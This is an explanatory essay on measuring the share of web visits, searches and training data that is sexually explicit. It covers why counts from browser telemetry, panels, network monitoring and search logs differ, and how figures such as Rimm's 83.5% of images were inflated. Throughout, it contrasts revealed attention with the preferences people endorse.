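# Explicit sexual content in web data and naive inference about what people want

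## What is counted, and what is inferred from it

Explicit content is text or imagery that depicts sexual activity or nudity to arouse. It makes up a measurable share of web visits and searches, of the images and text that companies collect to train AI models, and of conversations with chatbots. Published figures for that share differ greatly, often because they are percentages of different things.

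The share of web data that is sexually explicit matters partly because software now learns about people from records of what they do online. If a machine learned what people want from what they look at, what it inferred from the explicit part would depend on how large that part is and how far looking at something is evidence of wanting it.

The idea of inferring what people want from their behaviour comes from economics. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines revealed preferences as the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions, and notes that economists usually treat these as the person's true interests too. In AI, one of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's three principles for beneficial machines is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence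 Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020). *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82% used preferences as a proxy for values. The evidence in that research is typically a rater, human or machine, choosing the better of two model answers, which is a fairly deliberate act. Online platforms use cruder evidence, such as clicks and viewing time.

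### From a want to a conclusion

A person may act on a want, and the act may leave a record. Somebody then gathers records into a dataset, and a learner draws a conclusion from it. Each step can go wrong independently.

People can act without the desire their actions suggest, or have the desire and not act on it. One person opens an adult site out of desire, another out of boredom or because an advertisement opened it for him. A third has the same desire as the first but shares a laptop with her children and opens nothing. What people do also depends on defaults that others chose. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed how employees joined the retirement savings plan. Six months after starting work, between 25% and 43% of new staff were in the plan when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave. The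 employees' wishes are unlikely to have changed that much. Defaults affect viewing in the same way when a video plays unless the viewer stops it.

A log records little about what a person did. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, used six months of records from a news app to compare what users said they liked, what the app recommended and what they clicked. The three overlapped only in part. Recommendation lists contained the clicked article 11.29% of the time, against 9.13% for a chance baseline, and many clicks came by other routes through the app. A click showed only that somebody had opened an article, not how long they stayed. Inaction is even harder to interpret. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which describes a system of the same name that builds user profiles from such records, points out that a person who scrolls past something may dislike it or may just be busy.

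A web page, by contrast, records that someone published it, perhaps to make money or improve a search ranking. Its presence on the web does not show how many people looked at it.

AI developers get web pages mainly from web crawls, which are collections of public pages that a program has copied automatically. The crawl most used for training comes from a small nonprofit, Common Crawl, whose October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages, only a small part of the web. Common Crawl's staff, interviewed by Baack (2024) for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, reject the occasional description of the archive as a copy of the internet. The crawler chooses sites by harmonic centrality, which measures how many links lead to a site from other sites and how directly. The higher a site scores, the more likely the crawler is to visit it and the more pages it takes.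 It collects the text and code of pages but rarely their images, and it stays out of sites that block it, such as Facebook.

That measure does not include visits, so an adult site with heavy traffic but few links from elsewhere would leave less trace in such a crawl than a well-linked site that hardly anybody reads. In *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, a guide to querying the archive, davanstrien (2026) warns that its counts are captures and do not measure popularity. One month's total for a website is also a poor guide to how much of that site the whole archive holds, because the crawler returns less and less often to pages that never change (Common Crawl, 2026).

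Developers seldom train on the crawl as it comes. They filter it into a pretraining corpus, the large body of text, or of images paired with text, from which a model first learns. For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) puts the crawl data at 45 terabytes of compressed text before filtering and 570 gigabytes after, or about 400 billion tokens. (A token is the word fragment in which language models read and write.)

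Some filters remove pages that contain words on a forbidden list. Others use an NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier, a program that scores an image or passage for explicit content, with a chosen cut-off above which an item counts as explicit. Researchers use the same tools to measure prevalence, the share of items in a collection that are explicit, so the measured prevalence depends on the cut-off. A low cut-off will include swimwear and breastfeeding advice, while a high one will miss some erotica. Baack notes that a popular word list aimed at pornography also removed harmless pages from LGBTQ communities.

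The last element is the learner. The simplest kind is a naive learner, which uses how often a behaviour or a kind of content appears as the measure of how much people want it. A later section models this formally. A language model trained on a corpus learns which words tend to follow which. It becomes a naive learner only if somebody, or some later stage of training, also treats those frequencies as a record of what people want.

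### Revealed attention and endorsed preference

Even complete and accurate records would show only revealed attention, meaning what people clicked, searched, watched or typed. An endorsed preference is what a person wants on reflection and would stand by. The two often coincide. Beshears and colleagues give the example of a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. Someone serving her can rely on that choice without a theory of her deeper interests.

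In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or he may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl out of reach. Refilling a bowl of salad would be fine, but a generous host who assumes that the guest wants more chips because he ate them can make matters worse. The paper's main point is that an online platform that cares only about its users' welfare can still serve them badly if it infers their preferences from their engagement.

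Behavioural economics offers an account of how a person can plan one thing and then do another. Beshears and colleagues describe someone who gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. A task takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later. Well in advance, she halves both amounts, so the task is worth −2 + 3 = +1 and she plans to do it. When the day comes, the effort counts in full, the task is worth −4 + 3 = −1, and she puts it off. With the signs reversed, the same arithmetic describes a pleasure now that brings harm later, which she plans to forgo but then indulges in. A browsing log would record the indulgence but not the plan, so the log alone cannot show whether much viewing of explicit content fits this pattern.

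Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that any given behaviour is consistent with many different sets of goals, so a learner must assume something about how rational people are before it can infer what they want. A visit to an adult site, for example, fits enjoyment, compulsion and idle curiosity equally well. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, mention a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit. A learner that assumes he is almost perfectly rational may conclude that he truly prefers to smoke.

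Behaviour is still useful evidence, and asking people what they want doesn't reliably solve the problem. In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI system better through choices than through written prompts. As few as two choices matched the predictive value of a prompt, largely because the subjects had trouble putting their preferences into words. But they made those choices to communicate something, which is true of very few clicks. Asking people to reflect is also difficult because their answers depend on when they are asked. In a dialogue that Lyngs and colleagues stage between technology executives, one wants to minimise the regret users feel when they look back on what they did, and a colleague objects that people might have regretted the alternative even more. Endorsed preference is therefore much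 harder to measure than attention, and even a perfect count of visits would not reveal it.

### Denominators

Even as a measure of attention, a percentage means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. The following example uses an invented population to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose 100 people make 5,000 web visits in a week. Seventy of them never open an adult site, 25 make 2 visits each to adult sites, and 5 make 40 each, for a total of 50 + 200 = 250 adult visits. Adult sites therefore get 5% of all visits but reach 30% of the people, and the 5 heavy users make 80% of the adult visits. If each adult visit transfers 100 megabytes, because it usually involves video, and any other visit transfers 10, adult sites account for 25,000 of the 72,500 megabytes transferred, or about 34% of the data.

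So a headline could put "the share of the internet that is porn" in this population at 5%, 30% or 34%, each with sound arithmetic. The figures also depend on different people's behavior. If the 25 light users switched all their adult visits to other sites, the share of visits would fall only from 5% to 4%, but reach would fall from 30% to 5%. If instead the 5 heavy users switched half of their adult visits to other sites, the share of visits would fall to 3% and reach would stay at 30%.

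Real measurements use at least eight denominators:

| Denominator | What counts as one | What can move the share when wants stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | A website, whatever its traffic | How cheaply publishers can open new ones |
| Pages | An address on the web or in a crawl | Links, blocking, the crawler's rules |
| Visits | An arrival at a site | Pop-ups, and the log's rule for when a new visit begins |
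| Minutes | Time with a page open | Autoplay, forgotten tabs |
| Bytes | Data moved | Video quality |
| Searches | A query typed into a search engine | Whether people already know the address they want |
| Tokens | A word fragment in a text | The length of documents, filtering |
| People | Anyone who does it at least once | The length of the period |

The choice of measure matters for ordinary websites as well. Participants in *How we browse* (2021) averaged 146 minutes and 968 browsing actions a day, and some categories of site, including leisure and multimedia, ranked high on one measure and low on the other. Social media rank lower by page views, according to *Way back then* (2022), because scrolling loads new material without opening a new page. Training data has the same problem. Baack writes that more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl, while *Documenting Large Webtext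 Corpora* gives 60% of the data. The 80% figure is a share of the text OpenAI collected, and the 60% figure is a share of what the model read in training, where OpenAI used smaller sources, such as Wikipedia, more heavily than in proportion to their size.

Each of the following sections covers one kind of measurement, because a share of visits and a share of tokens cannot be averaged into a single number for the web.

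A naive learner with only the visit totals for the invented population would infer that everybody wants 5% of their visits to be to adult sites. That is too high for the seventy who never go and, if all hundred people browse about equally, far too low for the five who go most. Separate records for each person would correct that error, but they would not show whether those five are content with their forty visits a week or have been trying for months to stop.

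## The share of visits, time and data that goes to pornography

Nobody has a complete record of which websites people visit, so researchers use partial records from browsers, volunteer panels or internet providers' networks. Private browsing, phone apps and shared connections distort each kind differently, so two studies can disagree even when they use the same denominator.

Nearly all of these studies count adult sites rather than explicit content. They identify adult sites using a classification service or a blocklist and count everything on a site the same way, so an explicit post on X or Reddit counts as social media. Lists of adult sites can also include sites that aren't pornography services. For its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), the British communications regulator Ofcom used a list of 21,000 adult sites that included the lingerie chain Ann Summers. Ofcom removed the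 chain before ranking the leading pornography services.

### Browser telemetry

The largest sample comes from telemetry, the usage reports that a program sends back to its maker. *A World Wide View of Browsing the World Wide Web* (Ruth, Fass and colleagues, 2022) uses reports from several hundred million users of Google's Chrome browser who had agreed to share their browsing history. Google gave the researchers ranked lists of sites for each country but not each site's traffic, so they assigned every rank the share of traffic that sites at that rank receive worldwide. They then added up the shares by category for the top 10,000 sites and averaged the results across 45 countries. They took the categories from the internet company Cloudflare, checked ten random sites in each, and kept only the categories where at least eight were correctly labelled.

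On Android phones in February 2022, adult sites took 18% of browsing time, more than any other category. On Windows computers, video streaming took the most time, at 33%. Ruth and colleagues show the other adult shares only as bars in a chart. Adult sites' share of page loads was below the 20–25% that went to search engines, the leading category on both kinds of device. Pornography sites tended to have a larger share of time than of page loads on phones, and a smaller one on computers.

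The 18% is a share of time in the phone's browser, and people mostly watch YouTube and Netflix in apps, which the telemetry misses. If browsers accounted for a tenth of the time people spend on their phones, 18% of browser time would be less than 2% of phone time. The averaging also gives Uruguay the same weight as India. But Chrome does not report private browsing, where the adult share is presumably higher. Ruth and colleagues could not measure app use or private browsing.

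### Panels and traffic estimates

A panel is a group of people who agree to let a company or a university track them. *How Americans Spend Their Time Online* (Lazer, Ozturan and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of 4,608 Americans who installed a browser extension on their personal computers. The extension recorded how long each tab was in view between June 2024 and December 2025. Social media and email each took about a quarter of the time, and adult sites took very little.

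In Northeastern University's *Gmail first, everything else later* (2026), Ozturan attributes the near-zero figure to private mode, which participants were free to use and the extension did not record. Participants also knew what data the extension collected, because they had to pass a quiz on it before they could join, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how much pornography Americans watch on their computers.

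The measurement company Comscore runs a commercial panel that records some adult viewing, though it also misses private browsing. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used its records of about 550,000 American internet users from 2022 to 2024. Time on adult sites averaged 4.5 minutes a week per device. That average depends heavily on the mix of devices, because phones averaged 18.8 minutes and computers 2.3, and 87% of the devices were computers. With equal numbers of phones and computers, the same behaviour would average about 10.5 minutes.

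Lazer and colleagues' participants browsed for 1.8 to 3.2 hours a day, depending on their age group. The computer figure of 2.3 minutes a week would be 0.2% to 0.3% of that. The comparison is rough because the two panels differ in many ways, but adult sites took up well below 1% of tracked desktop time in both.

Use was also uneven. Two thirds of the devices in the Comscore panel never visited an adult site. Among those that did, the top third averaged 36.8 minutes a week and the bottom third 0.13. Those figures imply that about 11% of all devices accounted for roughly nine tenths of the time, an even more uneven distribution than in the previous section's invented population.

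Analytics firms such as Similarweb estimate the traffic of individual sites by combining several ways of monitoring users. In *The Web Unpacked* (2024), Xavier took Similarweb's figures for about 250,000 sites from August to October 2023 and grouped the sites into 187 categories. Adult sites came fifth by visits, behind search engines, news, film and video streaming, and social networks. Xavier plots the adult total without giving a percentage, but the top five categories together took half of the traffic, so adult sites, as the smallest of the five, can't have taken more than about 10%.

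Xavier cites two tests of Similarweb's visit estimates. In one, on 86 sites, the estimates were off by 20% in a consistent direction. In the other, on 485 Czech sites, they differed from a local measurement by 42% on average, but the rankings agreed almost perfectly. The fifth-place ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any exact share.

### Monitoring a network

Private mode stops a browser from keeping a history, but the traffic still crosses the provider's network. For *Characterizing web pornography consumption from passive measurements* (2019), Morichetta, Trevisan and Vassio recorded the web traffic of about 15,000 Italian broadband lines from March 2014 to March 2017. They could read page addresses in transit because the big pornography sites did not yet encrypt their pages. Pornhub's owner, then called MindGeek, switched to encryption in April 2017, so nobody could repeat the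 study the same way today.

The researchers used a trained classifier to separate the pages people chose to open from the images and scripts that load with them. A site counted as pornographic if it appeared on at least two of three public lists, which covered forums as well as video sites. The method missed browsing on phones that weren't connected to the home Wi-Fi. It would also miss anyone using a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic and sends it through another server.

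About 12% of the lines reached a pornography site on any given day, 27% over a week, and 38% over the whole of October 2016. For comparison, 45% of lines reached YouTube daily and 60% reached Facebook. If each day's 12% had been a new random sample, about 98% of lines would have reached a pornography site by the end of the month. Instead, mostly the same lines returned, and those that reached a site at all did so on about ten days of the month on average. A line usually serves a household, so these percentages don't measure the share of people who visited.

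Morichetta and colleagues approximated individual users by treating each browser on a line as a separate person. Among the users who visited pornography sites that month, 76% did so on five days or fewer and 8% on more than fifteen. Most sessions lasted less than 15 minutes on a computer and less than 10 on a phone. The median session included five or six pages, and 28% of sessions ended after one or two. On a day when they visited, half of the users spent less than 18 minutes in total, but almost a quarter spent at least 40. These daily times barely changed over three years, even as the smartphone's share of sessions rose from 27% to 42%.

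A longer version of the work, *Understanding Web Pornography Usage from Traffic Analysis* (Morichetta, Trevisan and colleagues, 2021), also counted the rest of the web traffic on those lines. By its totals, pornography made up 1.1% of the sites, 4.7% of the page visits and 11% of the sessions. Its share of page visits is lower than its share of sessions because pornography sessions averaged 14 pages and other sessions averaged 35. All three shares cover the same households over the same three years.

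Even so, the 4.7% and the 11% are too high as shares of all browsing, because the count left out encrypted traffic. By then Google and Facebook encrypted their traffic and the pornography sites did not, so the total was missing much of the ordinary web.

None of these studies reports pornography's share of bytes, so they can't settle the often-repeated claim that it makes up 30% of internet traffic. Page counts are a poor substitute because pages with video use much more data, and YouTube and Netflix are heavy with video too.

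### Rankings of single sites

Many people know the scale of online pornography from rankings of websites by traffic. Wright, Tokunaga and Herbenick (2023) found in *But Do Porn Sites Get More Traffic than TikTok, OpenAI, and Zoom?* that XVideos, Pornhub and XNXX ranked above Amazon, Netflix, Yahoo, TikTok, OpenAI and Zoom. According to a summary by the campaign group Culture Reframed, XVideos had 700 million more visits than Amazon, and people spent longer on it than on almost any other site in the comparison.

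Brown and colleagues cite estimates from the analytics firm Semrush that the top five adult sites received about 8.9 billion visits in April 2026. Only Google, with 93.8 billion, and YouTube, with 51.1 billion, had more, though this compares the combined total for five sites with the totals for individual sites. If the web as a whole still received about the 781 billion monthly visits that Xavier estimated for 2023, the five sites accounted for about 1% of visits.

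A site's high rank partly reflects how concentrated its category is. Ruth and colleagues found that people in different countries tend to use the same adult sites, whereas banks, schools and government services are national. Online shops also split their traffic, since companies like Amazon run a separate address for each country. A billion visits to banks could be spread over thousands of sites, none near the top of a global ranking, while in the Comscore panel three sites accounted for half of all the time spent on pornography. TikTok, Netflix and Zoom get fewer web visits because people also use their apps. A ranking by visits also doesn't show how many people made them, which matters when so few devices account for most of the time spent on pornography.

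### What age checks did to the counts

On 25 July 2025 Britain began to enforce age checks on pornography sites, using methods such as face scans or identity documents. Pornhub received 3.6 million British visits the day before and 1.9 million on 8 August, a fall of 47%, according to Similarweb figures in The Guardian's *UK traffic to popular porn sites slumps after age checks introduced* (2025). Visits to XVideos also fell by 47%, and visits to xHamster fell by 39%.

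Later figures for the fall in British traffic differ because they cover different sets of sites. Pornhub reported a 77% fall in its own British visitors, according to the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*. Ofcom put the fall in visits to all pornography sites at almost a third, according to heise online's *Online age check leads to less traffic on porn sites*. Pornhub had introduced age checks, which many of its competitors lacked. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular services in Britain had age checks and another ten blocked British visitors.

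Ofcom also followed 58 services from April 2025 to January 2026. Visitor numbers fell sharply at those that introduced age checks and stayed broadly stable at those that never did, although 10 of the 17 services without checks grew. One of them went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000. Ofcom suggests that people moved to other sites, used fewer sites, or turned to VPNs that Similarweb does not always detect. VPN use did surge, according to The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks*, which draws on Ofcom's annual survey of internet use. X and Reddit also introduced checks for adult material but saw no comparable drop in traffic, according to the news site DESIblitz. Most people visit them for other things, so a rise or fall in explicit viewing would hardly affect their total traffic.

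The age checks also affect visit counts, because someone who leaves when asked for identification has still made a visit. Ofcom tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14 after the checks came in and found that 8% of the children visited a pornography service in a month. But 87% of those visits lasted less than 30 seconds, and some got no further than the age check.

American data give a better idea of where the traffic went. Twenty-five states have passed age-check laws since 2023, and Pornhub responded in nearly all of them by blocking all users there. Brown and colleagues compared devices in those states with devices in states where Pornhub was still available, before and after each closure. Comscore has a home location for each panel member, so people who used a VPN to appear to be in another state were still counted in their own.

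Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, and the researchers attribute most of what remained to VPNs. Time on the 25 biggest adult sites combined fell by only about 10%. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on those sites, about 50 were already on sites that ignored the law, and stayed there. Another 30 continued through VPNs, and 10 moved to sites without checks. The other 10 stopped, though the study covers only the two months after a closure.

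Many traffic counts locate visitors by their internet addresses. An analyst using that method would have placed the 30 hours that went through VPNs somewhere else, counted only 60 hours out of the original 100, and reported a fall of 40%, four times the real one. Britain's fall of almost a third may be overstated for the same reason, though nobody has published a comparable breakdown there.

Search data show a similar pattern. *Age verification and public adaptation*, a study of the American laws, found that searches for a large site that didn't check ages rose by 48.1% over three months and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. Traffic can also move when supply changes. When Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for MindGeek over allegations of non-consensual content, the company deleted 80% of its videos overnight. Madio, Mitchell and colleagues estimate that it lost 37–51% of its visits,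 and that probably all of those visits had moved to other sites within six months.

It is very unlikely that millions of people in Britain stopped wanting pornography in the last week of July 2025. Getting it now took more effort and meant giving up some privacy. Even the 10 hours in 100 that disappeared in the American study don't show that a desire had gone, because some people may still have wanted to watch, but not enough to show identification or set up a VPN. The laws did produce some evidence about how strong people's wants are, since people who set up a VPN presumably wanted it more than those who gave up. But only someone who knows about the law can read the data that way. A naive learner with only the visit counts would have concluded that British desire for Pornhub fell by 47% in fifteen days, and that some of it had moved to whichever countries the VPN servers were in.

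## The share of web searches that are sexual

Search engines record what people ask for before they reach any site. The best-known estimate of the share of searches that are sexual comes from Ogi Ogas and Sai Gaddam, who wrote *A Billion Wicked Thoughts*. They put it at roughly 13% for the year from July 2009, according to Truthdig's *The Internet and Human Sexuality*. Other counts range from under 4% to almost 17%. Some of that spread reflects real change since the 1990s, but much of it comes from how researchers turn search logs into percentages.

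### From a log to a percentage

A query log lists searches in the order people made them. *Sexual Information Seeking on Web Search Engines* (Spink, Koricich and colleagues, 2004) used logs from February 2001 from two search engines: AltaVista, whose users were mostly American, and AlltheWeb, whose users were mostly German and Norwegian. The researchers drew a random sample of several thousand queries from each. Each log entry held the words typed, the time and an anonymous code for the user. With the codes and times, the researchers could put each person's searches in order and group them into sessions.

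Two of the researchers then read the queries. They marked one as sexual only if it explicitly asked for sexual information, pictures or text, and they left out medical queries. Each rechecked 2,000 of the other's decisions, and they settled every disagreement by discussion. They classified 4.5% of AlltheWeb queries and 3.5% of AltaVista queries as sexual. But another study by Spink's group found 10.8% for AlltheWeb in the same year. That study sorted queries by general topic, and its sexual category probably included questions about sexuality that the stricter rule excluded.

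Counting only searches that contain an explicit word also leaves out ambiguous ones. The internet company AOL released a log of its customers' searches in 2006, and Gomes's Wall Street Journal column *What Are Web Surfers Seeking* lists the people whose nude pictures those customers looked for most, with Paris Hilton third. Someone who typed only her name may have wanted the pictures or gossip, and a coder who sees only the query can't tell which.

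Website names are hard to classify for a different reason. A coder has to recognise them, or a word list has to include them. SparkToro's *We analyzed 332 million queries over 21 months* (2024) used a language model to sort Google searches by topic. The adult category included many names of sites that the study's author had not known were pornographic. About a third of all searches were made to reach a website the person already had in mind. When people open the same site from a bookmark, the visit doesn't appear in search data.

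Stark, in *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*, classified search results rather than the words people searched for. He was working for the US Justice Department, which was defending a law meant to keep children away from online pornography. He drew a random sample from the roughly 1.3 billion searches made in one week at AOL, MSN and Yahoo, and a team looked at the first ten results for each sampled search. About 6.0% of searches returned at least one adult page, though only 1.7% of the pages returned were adult. The 6.0% includes innocent searches that happened to return pornography.

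Researchers also have to decide what counts as one search. AOL (2006) describes its log as 36.4 million lines from 657,426 users over three months, including 21.0 million new queries and 7.9 million requests for the next page of results. The log has only 10.2 million distinct queries. Earlier studies that Spink and colleagues cite found that people looking for sexual material viewed more pages of results than others did. Counting next-page requests as searches would therefore give a higher sexual share than counting only new queries.

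The sexual shares of queries, sessions and searchers can differ widely. Suppose 100 people make 2,500 queries in 1,000 sessions over a month. Fifteen of them look for something sexual in one session each, typing two queries. Another five do so in three sessions each, typing ten queries per session. Together they make 30 + 150 = 180 sexual queries in 15 + 15 = 30 sessions, which is 7.2% of queries, 3% of sessions and 20% of searchers. If half of the five heavy users' sexual queries repeated something they had typed earlier that day, a study that dropped such repeats, as SparkToro's did, would put the share of queries at 4.3%.

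Counting sessions instead of queries can reverse a comparison. For every 1,000 queries in the 2001 samples, AlltheWeb had 46 sexual queries and AltaVista had 36. But AlltheWeb's came from 24 sessions and AltaVista's from 32, because sexual sessions on AlltheWeb were longer. Nearly half of AlltheWeb's sexual sessions also included searches for something else, so labeling the whole session sexual would overstate its sexual content. Gomes found that 14% of the people in the AOL log had made an explicit search, more than twice the share Stark found for searches from about the same time.

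### The figures since 1997

| Period | Searches | Sexual share | What counted as sexual | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Excite | 16.8% | General topic of the query | Spink and colleagues |
| 1999 | Excite | 7.5% | General topic of the query | Spink and colleagues |
| 2001 | Excite | 8.5% | General topic of the query | Spink and colleagues |
| 2001 | AlltheWeb | 4.5% | Explicit request | Spink and colleagues |
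| 2001 | AltaVista | 3.5% | Explicit request | Spink and colleagues |
| 2005–06 | AOL, MSN and Yahoo | 6.0% | Adult page in the first ten results | Stark |
| 2009–10 | Dogpile | 13% | Any erotic content | Truthdig |
| 2023–24 | Google, United States | 3.6% | Language model's choice of topic | SparkToro |

The three figures for Excite, a popular search engine of the 1990s, are the only ones that show how the share changed on a single engine. For each figure, researchers classified about 2,500 queries by hand. The small rise between 1999 and 2001 could be due to chance, but the much larger fall before 1999 could not.

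*Sexual and pornographic Web searching* (Spink, Partridge and Jansen, 2006) reviewed log studies covering 1997 to 2005 and concluded that the share of searches that were sexual had dropped below 4%. A decline is believable, but its size is uncertain because the later logs came from different search engines. Search Engine Watch's *Sex Is Still A Top Search Term* raised this objection to an earlier version of the series, which ended with Vivisimo, an engine with a more academic audience.

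The same article printed a list of popular searches from the keyword company Wordtracker, with "sex" first and "porn" second. Such lists make sexual searching look more common than it is. Spink and colleagues found that people looking for sexual material use a limited vocabulary, so their searches concentrate on a few terms, while searches for everything else are spread over millions. When Stark tested Wordtracker's 685 most popular queries, 37.1% of those searches returned an adult page, six times the share for searches in general. Search engines' own published lists made sexual searching look less common than it was, because the companies often removed sexual terms before publishing them.

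Bill Tancer of Hitwise, a company that tracked the online activity of 10 million people, also reported a fall. He said that pornography had dropped from 20% of searches to about 10% in a decade, according to Reuters' *Social Sites In, Porn Out for Web Surfers* (2008). The article does not clearly distinguish searches for pornography from visits to pornography sites, so it is unclear which the 10% describes.

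### Ogas and Gaddam's 13%

Ogas and Gaddam got their data from Dogpile, a site that sends each search to several engines and combines the results. Its SearchSpy page displayed people's searches as they came in. Ogas and Gaddam wrote a program to copy them, and it collected about 400 million between July 2009 and July 2010. They classed about 55 million as searches for erotic content. Vasey and Abild (2013) give 52 million in their review of the book, *A Billion Wicked Thoughts*, which fits the 13% figure better.

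Ogas and Gaddam attribute these searches to about 2 million people, two thirds of them in the United States, which would be 26 to 28 searches per person over the year. They sorted the searches by interest and ranked the interests by popularity. Twenty interests covered 80% of the sexual searches, and 35 covered 90%. The ranking counts searches, so a person who searched for the same thing every night counted hundreds of times as much as someone who searched for it once.

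The 13% is hard to reconcile with the academic studies. Search Engine Watch's *Business Searching Beats Sex Queries & Who's Handing Out The Query Data* reports that Spink's group also had logs from Dogpile. If the sexual share there was close to 4% in 2005, it would have had to triple in about five years while the web's audience kept widening. More likely, the two teams counted different things. Ogas and Gaddam's example of an erotic wish is the actor Zac Efron in his bathing suit, and Spink's coders might well not have counted a search for that as sexual. The 13% is reasonable as a broad count of erotic interest on Dogpile, but it does not describe web searches in general.

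McMillan, in *How Much of the Internet Is Porn*, reports another of their figures, that the 13% was down from an estimated 40–50% ten years earlier. That estimate is much less well supported than the figures from Spink's group, which had actual logs from that time and published how it classified them. The group found 7.5% in 1999, and its highest figure, from 1997, was 16.8%. The 40–50% may have come from a list of top search terms, which Stark's test shows can produce a number nearly that high.

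McMillan also reports that 42,337 of the million most visited websites offered sexual content. Ogas and Gaddam took the million from a ranking by the traffic company Alexa, according to Discover's *5 Things That Internet Porn Reveals About Our Brains*. The result is 4.2% of the most popular million sites, though McMillan describes it as about 4% of sites on the internet. A count of sites does not measure their share of visits.

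### Why the share fell

The sexual share of searches in the Excite logs more than halved between 1997 and 1999, as the people searching changed. Young men dominated the early web, and sex and technology were two of the most popular subjects, according to the Pew Research Center (2005). As the rest of the public came online, they brought other interests. A naive learner would mistake the drop for a fall in people's desire for sexual material.

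People also found more uses for the web. AccessWDUN reported that searches about commerce, travel, employment and the economy rose from 13.3% of Excite's total in 1997 to 24.7% in 2001. The sexual share could therefore have fallen without anyone losing interest. If the number of sexual searches had stayed the same, other searches would have had to grow to only about two and a half times their original number to bring the sexual share from 16.8% down to 7.5%. Tancer's theory for the later fall was different: social networks left young people no time for adult sites.

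A third reason is that people new to the web have to search for pornography, but once they know a site they can go straight to it. This would lower the sexual share of searches even if visits to pornographic sites were rising. The American age-check laws seem to have had the opposite effect, sending people back to search engines to find sites that didn't check ages.

### What outsiders can measure now

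Search companies have the data to settle most of these questions, but they rarely share it. Spink called them "very cagey" in the University of Pittsburgh's *Percentage of Sex-Related Web Searches Is Down by About Half Since 1997*. AOL's release showed them the risk of sharing, because some users could be identified from what they had typed even though AOL had replaced their names with numbers. Google fought the Justice Department's subpoena that same year, and the court made it hand over a sample of the web pages in its index but no searches.

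SparkToro, an audience research company, found that 3.6% of searches were sexual, which is the newest figure from a large log. The analytics firm Datos supplied the searches, which were made on about 130,000 American phones and computers between January 2023 and September 2024. They include searches where the user didn't click any result. "Pornhub" was among the 148 most common terms, alongside "YouTube" and "weather".

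The study covers only terms that the panel searched for at least 100 times, and SparkToro estimates that this leaves out about 40% of searches. Rare terms are probably less often sexual, given how few words sexual searches use, so including them might lower the share. Including image searches, which SparkToro also left out, would probably raise it. They make up almost 11% of Google use, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *1/3rd Don't Use Google Search (Web) All That Much*. If a fifth of them were sexual, the combined share would be about 5.4%.

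The language model's mistakes could also have skewed the adult share. It agreed with SparkToro's hand labels 96% of the time, but the remaining 4% is larger than the whole adult category, so the effect depends on which topics it confused. Counting queries also gives more weight to people who search a lot. SparkToro found in a separate study that American desktop users made an average of 126 Google searches a month in 2024, while the median was 53. Even with these problems, 3.6% is better evidence about ordinary American searching today than the 13% from Dogpile.

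Google Trends, Google's public tool for following search terms, can't show what share of all searches are sexual. It takes a term's share of searches in a chosen place and period and rescales it so that the highest point is 100. If searches for a site double in a week, the chart looks the same whether they rose from one search in a thousand to two or from one in a million to two. Trends is useful for seeing when interest in a term rose, where it is highest, or which of two terms is more common, but it doesn't give the number of searches or the total for a subject like pornography, which people look for under thousands of names. Google's annual Year in Search list is even less help because it ranks the terms whose traffic rose most since the year before (Associated Press, 2024), so a pornography site that was equally popular every year would never appear on it.

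## Famous prevalence figures and how they were inflated

The best-known figures for how much of the internet is pornography are far higher than most of the measurements in the last two sections. Senators, journalists and companies have put it at 83.5% of images, 37% of web pages and 30% of traffic. Each figure can be traced to a source that supports a much narrower claim than the one that spread.

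### Rimm's 83.5% of images

In 1995 the Georgetown Law Journal published an article on computer pornography by Martin Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. Rimm used data from two separate sources. The first was commercial adult bulletin boards, computers that customers dialled into directly and paid to download pictures from. He analysed 917,410 listings from these boards, mostly by reading the operators' descriptions of the files rather than the files themselves. The second was Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups that people could reach over the internet.

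The 83.5% figure comes from Usenet. Rimm counted 4,206 image posts in newsgroups he considered pornographic, "or 83.5% of the total posts", in a passage quoted in *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*, a critique by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. That implies a total of about 5,000 posts. They came from 32 newsgroups for sharing files, 17 of which Rimm had classed as pornographic. Usenet had more than 14,000 groups. So 83.5% was the share of image posts in the 32 chosen groups that appeared in those 17.

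Time magazine, which had exclusive early access, made the study its cover story. The story mentioned the 917,410 items in one sentence and the 83.5% in the next. It limited the percentage to newsgroups where people stored images, but readers could not tell that the 917,410 items came from somewhere else. Senator Charles Grassley then told the Senate that 83.5% of 900,000 images, all of them on the internet, were pornographic, applying a percentage from one dataset to another about 180 times as large.

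Time's writer, Philip Elmer-DeWitt, told AP (*Internet Porn Survey Debated*, 1995) that his draft had included a sentence distinguishing between bulletin boards, Usenet and the internet. He had to cut 50 lines, and he removed that sentence because it was clunky.

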